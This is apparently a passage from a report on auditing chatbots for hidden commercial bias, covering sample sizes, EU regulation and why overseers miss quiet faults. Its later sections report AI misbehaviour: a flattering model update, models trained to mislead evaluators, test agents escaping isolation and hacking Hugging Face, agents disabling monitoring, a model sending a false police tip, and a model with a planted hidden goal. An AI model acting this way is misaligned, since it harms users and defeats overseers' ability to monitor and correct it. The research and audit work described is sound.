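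Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. For every additional $1,000 in median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. This effect compounds, so if two neighbourhoods' median incomes differed by $50,000, the odds in the richer one would be about 36% (0.98^50) of those in the poorer one. Because 0.98 is a rounded figure, the true value could be from 28% to 47%.

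The audit cannot explain this pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated users may have had different kinds of conversations. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and advertising, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

How often users see advertisements depends heavily on what they ask. Lurie and colleagues collected fewer than three advertisements per hundred conversations overall, but the share was 10% to 14% for requests for product recommendations. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports a higher figure from SE Ranking, a search optimisation company that submitted 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found advertisements on 25% to 30% of commercial queries.

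In the audit by Lurie and colleagues, the advertisements were clearly separate from the chatbot's answers, as OpenAI had promised. OpenAI also promised that advertisers do not influence the answers, but counting advertisements cannot test this, because an answer could favor an advertiser without containing an advertisement.

The second audit, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), examined the answers to 117 requests for product recommendations that real people had written to chatbots. The researchers submitted each request three times to ChatGPT, to Google's Gemini and to Google Search, where they recorded the AI Overviews. They also sent the requests directly to OpenAI's and Google's models through APIs, the interfaces that other software uses to access them.

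The three consumer services presented their recommendations differently. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, with a phrase such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that named a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of its answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. They measured how similar two answers were with the Jaccard overlap, the number of products that appear in both answers divided by the number of different products across the two. Two lists of five products with two in common contain eight different products, so their overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

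| Service | Mean overlap between repeated requests | Products in common, if each list had five |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 0.421 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | 0.287 | 2.2 |
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | 1.5 |

Two ChatGPT answers to the same request differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview did. The answers actually overlapped somewhat more than the count showed, because it treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

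This variability makes screenshots weak evidence of bias. A screenshot of an answer that praises an advertiser doesn't show whether the chatbot gives that answer one time in ten or nine in ten.

### Why auditors have to use the consumer version

Many studies of chatbots use only APIs, which let auditors choose the model and submit thousands of requests automatically. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that API answers do not reliably show what consumers see. They sent each request to the API within a third of a second of receiving the consumer answer, then compared the websites displayed as sources. On average, the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12.0% of their websites, and those of Gemini shared 14.8%.

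Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation, which can be estimated by repeating requests. When the researchers repeated a request, the websites overlapped by 26.0% for the consumer version of ChatGPT and 37.9% for the API version. For Gemini, the figures were 29.8% and 43.0%. The overlap between the two versions of each chatbot was much lower than either version's overlap with itself, so chance can't explain all of the disagreement.

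ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than the consumer version, which cited more from technology magazines. An auditor who used only the API might conclude that ChatGPT relies too much on manufacturers' claims, when most of what its users see is independent reviews. The auditor would also miss any bias that existed only in the consumer version.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not determine what caused the differences. The consumer version of ChatGPT did not show which model it was running, so the researchers chose what seemed to be the same one for the API. They also used the chatbots from the Netherlands without logging in, so their results do not cover the personalised answers a long-standing user might receive.

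Users also can't tell from the displayed sources why a chatbot recommended something. Through the API, ChatGPT's web search returned an average of 37 pages per request, but the answer cited only about three. The uncited pages may or may not have influenced the answer.

### How many answers an audit needs

Because chatbot answers vary so much, an audit has to collect enough of them to distinguish a small bias from chance. Suppose a neutral chatbot names a sponsor's product in 20% of its answers and a slightly biased one in 26.8%. These are the illustrative rates used earlier for a slight tilt. An auditor wants two groups of answers, called arms, one with the sponsorship switched on and one with it switched off. The number of answers needed in each arm is approximately

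n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a bias when there is none (the 5% level). The value z₂ is 0.84 if the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real bias of this size (80% power). Putting in the numbers gives

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.196) / 0.068² ≈ 605

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 608 queries per arm, so an auditor would plan for about 610 in each, or 1,220 in total.

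The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times the sample. The table shows the formula's results for other rates, taken from the shares of participants who chose a sponsored book in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

| Rate with sponsorship (20% without) | Answers needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 22.4% | about 4,550 |
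| 26.8% | about 605 |
| 40.7% | about 74 |
| 61.2% | about 19 |

An auditor with suitable software can collect 1,220 chatbot answers in days, while a person who asks for one recommendation a week would need more than 23 years. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran 336 Google searches in one day, and SE Ranking submitted 50,000 prompts, enough for 40 audits of 1,220 answers each.

Collecting more answers would not solve the user's problem anyway, because users of a sponsored chatbot see only the sponsored version and have no neutral one to compare it with. If the neutral rate of 20% were public knowledge, a single sample of about 290 answers would be enough, but the sponsor's influence hides that rate.

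The formula assumes that every answer is independent of the others, and repeated answers to one question are not. If an auditor asks each question m times and the correlation between answers to the same question is r, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten repetitions of each question and a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question, the design effect is 2.8, so the auditor needs about 1,700 answers in each arm instead of 610. It is usually better to ask many different questions a few times each than a few questions many times. Asking the same questions in both arms also helps, because the auditor can then compare the two arms' answers to each question.

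Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 351 requests to each service. If they had been able to switch sponsorship on and off, and all the answers had been independent, they could at best have distinguished a rate of 20% from one of about 29%. They would probably have missed a smaller bias.

### How to test whether payment changes the answers

Neither audit had a comparison group, so neither could test whether payment changes a chatbot's answers. Lurie and colleagues recorded advertisements shown beside the answers, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recorded recommendations without knowing who had paid. Their results are consistent with both OpenAI's promise and a moderate hidden bias.

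An audit can't establish bias just by showing that ChatGPT recommends its 191 known advertisers more often than other companies, because hidden quality could also explain the difference. ChatGPT probably does recommend them more often, but companies that can afford to advertise on a new service tend to be large and well known, and a neutral chatbot would mention them often too.

Advertisers could make a proper test possible. Suppose 100 companies that were about to start advertising let an auditor choose at random which 50 would begin a month early. During that month, the auditor would use ordinary consumer accounts to ask for recommendations in every company's line of business. The auditor would then count how often the answers named each company, ignoring the labelled advertisements. If payment had no influence, the two groups should gain or lose mentions at about the same rate. The auditor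 could use the difference between the two rates to estimate the influence of payment as Qiu and Mei define it.

An auditor without such help could check whether recommendations shifted toward advertisers after ads were introduced. OpenAI extended its advertising to 31 European markets in August 2026, so the auditor could compare answers from before and after that date, in those countries and in others where advertising did not change. This evidence would be weaker, because OpenAI may have changed its models at the same time. Someone would also have had to start recording answers before August.

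*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has tilted an answer toward a product, because they have no access to its training data or methods. That is true of individual users, but auditors can find out whether payment changes a model's answers without seeing inside it. They need to compare answers in cases that differ only in payment. Such a test could still miss a general bias toward spending money, since that bias would not depend on which company had paid.

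### What European law will require of ChatGPT

Outsiders may soon have more information for audits. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The category covers search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal.

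According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties. It must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service and algorithms, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and users' well-being. The Commission adds in its full press release that it gains powers to investigate how ChatGPT and any related systems work, and that it will supervise OpenAI together with Ireland's media regulator.

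The designation brings requirements for audits and data access, though the Commission's announcement does not go into either. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, very large services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and respond to the auditor's recommendations. An auditor paid by its client has some reason to be lenient, so the Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits other business between the two. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors obtain evidence from the company and choose their methods.

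These audits check whether a company has met its duties under the Act. They do not have to test whether advertisers influence recommendations, and whether an audit does so may depend on how OpenAI and its auditor interpret systemic risk. The Commission's short list does not mention biased shopping advice, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say the risks OpenAI must address include risks to consumer protection in online purchasing.

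*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for independent researchers to get data. Researchers who pass an official vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks. Others, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The second route may yield less for a chatbot than for a social network, because most of what ChatGPT writes appears only in private conversations. Researchers would still need to ask ChatGPT their own questions or recruit users willing to donate their chats.

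OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, including who paid for each one. This would give auditors a list of advertisers, though it would not include any company that secretly paid to appear in the answers.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" and designated it as a search engine, but ChatGPT can recommend a vacuum cleaner without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, though they expect an answer only as the Commission starts supervising the company.

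The first companies designated under the Act had to comply from August 2023, and their first audit reports came out in late 2024. On a similar timetable, the public would not see an audit of ChatGPT until 2028.

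## What overseers of AI systems may miss

Overseers of an AI system, such as an AI company's safety team or a regulator, are responsible for finding and correcting its faults. They cannot read every conversation, so they depend on signs of trouble. If most of those signs come from users who notice something wrong, overseers will hear a lot about fabrications and little about hidden bias.

Hidden commercial bias can be a form of quiet misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its users or overseers want while each of its outputs looks acceptable. Quiet misalignment can also occur without a commercial motive. A chatbot may flatter people because flattery earned high ratings during training, and a hiring tool may describe some applicants more warmly than others.

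*Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares summaries that language models wrote about job candidates with different names. GPT-4o-mini wrote that one candidate's background suited a role's "collaborative and innovative environment" and that another's suited the role's "collaborative and communicative aspects". Both are compliments, and a recruiter who read only one would see nothing wrong. But the first summary scored 0.97 for agency (how far the wording presents someone as active and capable), while the second scored 0.06. The researchers chose this pair for its large gap, so it is not typical.

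### Which signals depend on someone noticing

Overseers learn about faults in five main ways.

| Signal | Does someone have to notice the fault first? | Likely result for a quiet fault |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Yes. A user has to notice it, blame the system and take the trouble to report it | Few complaints |
| User ratings | No, but a fault lowers the ratings only if it displeases someone | Ratings stay level or rise |
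| Incident reports | Yes. An employee or an outsider has to recognise that something happened | Few reports, often late |
| Sampled reviews | Yes, but the reviewer has to notice it instead of the user | Reviewers approve many faulty answers |
| Tests | Not in any single answer, but someone has to think of the fault beforehand | Nothing, if nobody wrote a test for it |

Complaint counts can badly misrepresent how common different faults are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot holds a million conversations, of which 5% contain a fabrication and a third favor a sponsor. Users notice half of the fabrications and 2% of the bias, and 1% of those who notice a fault complain. The company then receives 250 complaints about fabrications and 67 about bias. A manager who set priorities by complaint counts would put fabrication first, even though bias is nearly seven times as common.

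### A flattering update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training changes behind the update. During training, a model receives reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

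Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company had to choose between the experts' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update.

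OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

Users' approval misled OpenAI twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the model was ready. A larger A/B test would not have helped, since it would have measured the same preference more precisely. But users can also help expose this kind of fault, because OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals it monitored after the release. The change was large and sudden, so people could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before. They could not have made this comparison if ChatGPT had always flattered them, or had gradually started to over a year.

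### Why ratings reward flattery

Later experiments suggest that the users in OpenAI's A/B test were not unusual. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done, and found that they did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask if they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

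Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that challenged them. Those who used the flattering model felt about 25% more strongly that they had been right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the flattering model for similar advice. They also trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more. Many described the flattering models as "objective," "fair" or "honest." A company that asked users whether its model was honest would therefore have received a misleading answer.

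The experiments had no neutral version, so they cannot show whether participants liked flattery or disliked criticism. Each participant had only one conversation or read only one reply, and some might tire of a chatbot that always agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the market will correct the problem, because flattery brings users back, which gives developers little reason to reduce it. They suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before its release.

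### Human reviewers who follow biased advice

Overseers who don't want to rely on users' opinions can employ reviewers. Many organisations also have a person approve an AI system's recommendations before acting on them, expecting that person to catch the bad ones. Experiments on hiring suggest that reviewers are poor at catching bias.

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues, tested how biased recommendations affect 528 people screening job applications. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes the design. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and details such as names and membership of an Asian student union signalled their race. Participants had no advice in the first round, but in later rounds they saw recommendations that were neutral,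 moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the amount of bias.

When participants had no advice or neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favored one race, participants favored that race too, in up to 90% of cases. Since the four qualified candidates were equally good, a participant could defend almost any shortlist, and the bias was visible only across many shortlists. HCAMag reports that bias fell by only 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

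Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. Choices made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but just as much bias by nationality.

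Participants followed 55% of the AI's advice, according to an early summary by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, so they were not simply approving everything. But they rejected fair and unfair advice equally often. If a bank tracked how often its staff overruled the AI, they would appear attentive, and the bank might conclude that the safeguard was working. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

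Training a model on reviewers' approval can make its errors harder for them to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, is an early demonstration using models that are now old. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for the kinds of answers people approve of. In the study, evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks.

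Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models only for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions about texts, the models had not learned to explain their answers well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. An overseer who compared models by approval could reject the more accurate one.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine contrasts ChatGPT's factual errors, which millions of users have easily spotted, with discriminatory decisions in policing, medicine and sentencing, which human oversight has failed to prevent. It argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of whether human oversight works.

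### Why rare faults are easy to miss

Reviewers also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for target objects in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who seldom find anything seem to get used to answering "no" quickly. They catch many of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer, so haste may explain part of the effect.

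Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, researchers added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Very rare targets can be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

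Suppose reviewers of a chatbot performed like these players. If 1% of 100,000 answers contain a certain fault, reviewers catch 920 of the 1,000 faults and miss 80. The company then improves the chatbot until only 0.15% of its answers contain the fault. In another 100,000 answers, reviewers catch about 40 of the 150 faults and miss about 110. Reviewers now miss more faults than before, even though the company has removed 85% of them.

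Reading chatbot answers is different from searching images, so the size of the effect may differ. But its direction is worrying because newer models make fewer errors.

### A break-in and a false tip

Two incidents in July 2026 came to light in very different ways. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its own involvement on July 21.

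METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In November the attorney general of California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public and asking a court to order changes to its practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

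On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic notified them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry that they had not been told for months.

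The break-in was far more serious, which probably explains much of the difference in the response. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the false tip and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. But severity does not fully explain the difference in timing. Hugging Face had a security team watching its systems, while the police had a spam filter that hid the evidence. A tip that named an innocent person convincingly enough to pass the filter could have done more harm, and detectives might still not have known that a machine had written it.

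OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating with one another without permission, nearly two months before the security alert that exposed the activity. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system, but the leaders who handled the outage either did not know about the earlier observations or did not grasp their significance, and the tests resumed. Within days, the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

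Someone at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem, but the people who could act on it had not connected the evidence. The outage got attention because it stopped people from working. OpenAI's logs already contained a warning, which it found when it later searched them with better monitoring tools. Attempts to probe restricted systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

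### Checks that do not wait for complaints

Companies can avoid depending on complaints by reviewing a random sample of answers, including ones nobody has flagged. Random selection gives quiet faults the same chance of being reviewed as conspicuous ones, but reviewers still have to recognise the quiet ones. Suppose they read 300 randomly chosen answers and find no bias. If they never miss a biased answer, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all answers are biased. That limit rises to 3.3% if they notice only 30% of biased answers, and to almost 50% if they notice only 2%, in which case the company learns almost nothing from finding no bias.

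An overseer can measure the noticing rate by planting faults. Airports do this with software that projects images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener responds. Suppose an AI company secretly adds 40 faulty answers to a batch for review. The reviewers catch 12 of these, along with 9 real faults. Their noticing rate is 12/40, or 30%, and the estimated number of real faults in the batch is

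real faults = real faults found / noticing rate = 9 / 0.30 = 30

About 21 real faults have therefore slipped through. Without the planted ones, the company would have known only about the 9.

This estimate depends on real faults being as easy to spot as planted ones. If reviewers notice real faults only half as often, there are about 60. Reviewers could also have caught 12 out of 40 by chance with a true noticing rate anywhere from 18% to 45%, which would put the number of real faults between about 20 and 50. Planting also makes faults more common, which may keep reviewers more alert, so the 30% may overstate how well they perform on an ordinary day.

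A company could plant commercial bias by instructing its chatbot to favor a particular product, as researchers did in the experiment with sponsored books, and mixing the resulting answers with ordinary ones. Reviewers who read the answers one at a time would probably catch very few of the biased ones. If they caught none of the planted faults and found no real ones, the formula would become 0 divided by 0 and give no estimate. But the company would learn that reading single answers was the wrong way to look for this fault.

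Matched pairs like those outside auditors use work better for detecting bias. A company could swap which of two airlines is the sponsor, keep prices and schedules the same, and see if the chatbot's recommendation switches to the new sponsor. To test for flattery, it could describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and see if the chatbot sides with whoever is asking both times.

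*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) used such comparisons to find a bias that few employers would think to look for. When AI systems screened résumés from equally qualified candidates, they could favor those who expressed trust in AI. Over time, an employer using such a system might fill its committees with people inclined to delegate more decisions to AI. Its human overseers would then be less skeptical because of the bias they were supposed to catch. These comparisons reveal a bias only if the overseer already suspects whom it benefits, so an airline comparison would not have found this one.

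Overseers can also use AI to search sets of records too large for people to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three. The scan left out some transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and Anthropic did not find a fourth case, from January, until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity.

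The larger scan also found the four known cases again, which amounts to a small test with planted faults. This test is weak because a scan that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16. The four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the scan might do worse on cases that looked different. Models are also not always reliable reviewers. In one of Anthropic's case studies of misbehaving AI agents, an agent mislabelled a transcript.

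### Looking for an objective nobody has named

All these checks are easier when the overseer knows what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where they gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it.

Researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated scorers that companies use in training, even where the scorers were wrong. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed quirks of these scorers, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks, and it came to exploit others as well, including some it had seen only in the documents. The researchers designed this misalignment to be quiet. A user who received an odd recipe with chocolate in it would probably think the recipe was bad,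 not suspect the model.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had access to its training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three discovered the goal. They searched the training data, questioned the model, and used tools that link patterns of activity inside it to recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can, and did not discover the goal.

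This suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. The exercise was also easier than a real investigation. All the teams knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had a reason to keep looking. The researchers had instilled the goal with documents that described the quirks, which left clear evidence in the training data. A goal that emerged by accident from millions of user ratings might leave no such documents.

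### How far overseers resemble users

Overseers inside a company have much better evidence than users do. The company has the list of sponsors and the logs of every conversation, and it can ask the same question a thousand times with and without the sponsorship. If it misses a strong bias toward sponsors, the most likely reason is that nobody looked for one. OpenAI could have tested the GPT-4o update for flattery before releasing it, and has since added such tests.

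The comparison with users fits overseers better when they wait for someone to report a problem. Like users without feedback, they may keep trusting a system that deserves less trust. They may even grow more confident, because each month without a serious complaint looks like good performance.

Unlike a search ranking, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes it harder to oversee. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Comparing its test answers with a random sample of its real conversations can help show how large the difference is. But logs are not always complete. Boone reports that California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's discovery, announced in October,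 that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

A company may also want the bias. If a provider tells its chatbot to promote sponsors, the chatbot is misaligned only from the point of view of its users and outside overseers, and the provider's internal tests would measure how well the promotion worked. Employees might know all about the bias but have no authority to remove it. Flattery is a less deliberate version of the same problem, because a company can produce it without asking for it by training its models on users' approval and judging them by how often people return.

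Better tools inside the company do not solve this problem, so the overseer has to be someone who does not profit from the bias. METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face incident partly because OpenAI worked with them after a failure it could not have kept quiet. An outside overseer without a company's cooperation or the legal power to demand records is in much the same position as the team that could only exchange messages with the model. Commercial bias is still easier to find from outside than an unknown hidden goal, because the overseer already knows who would benefit.
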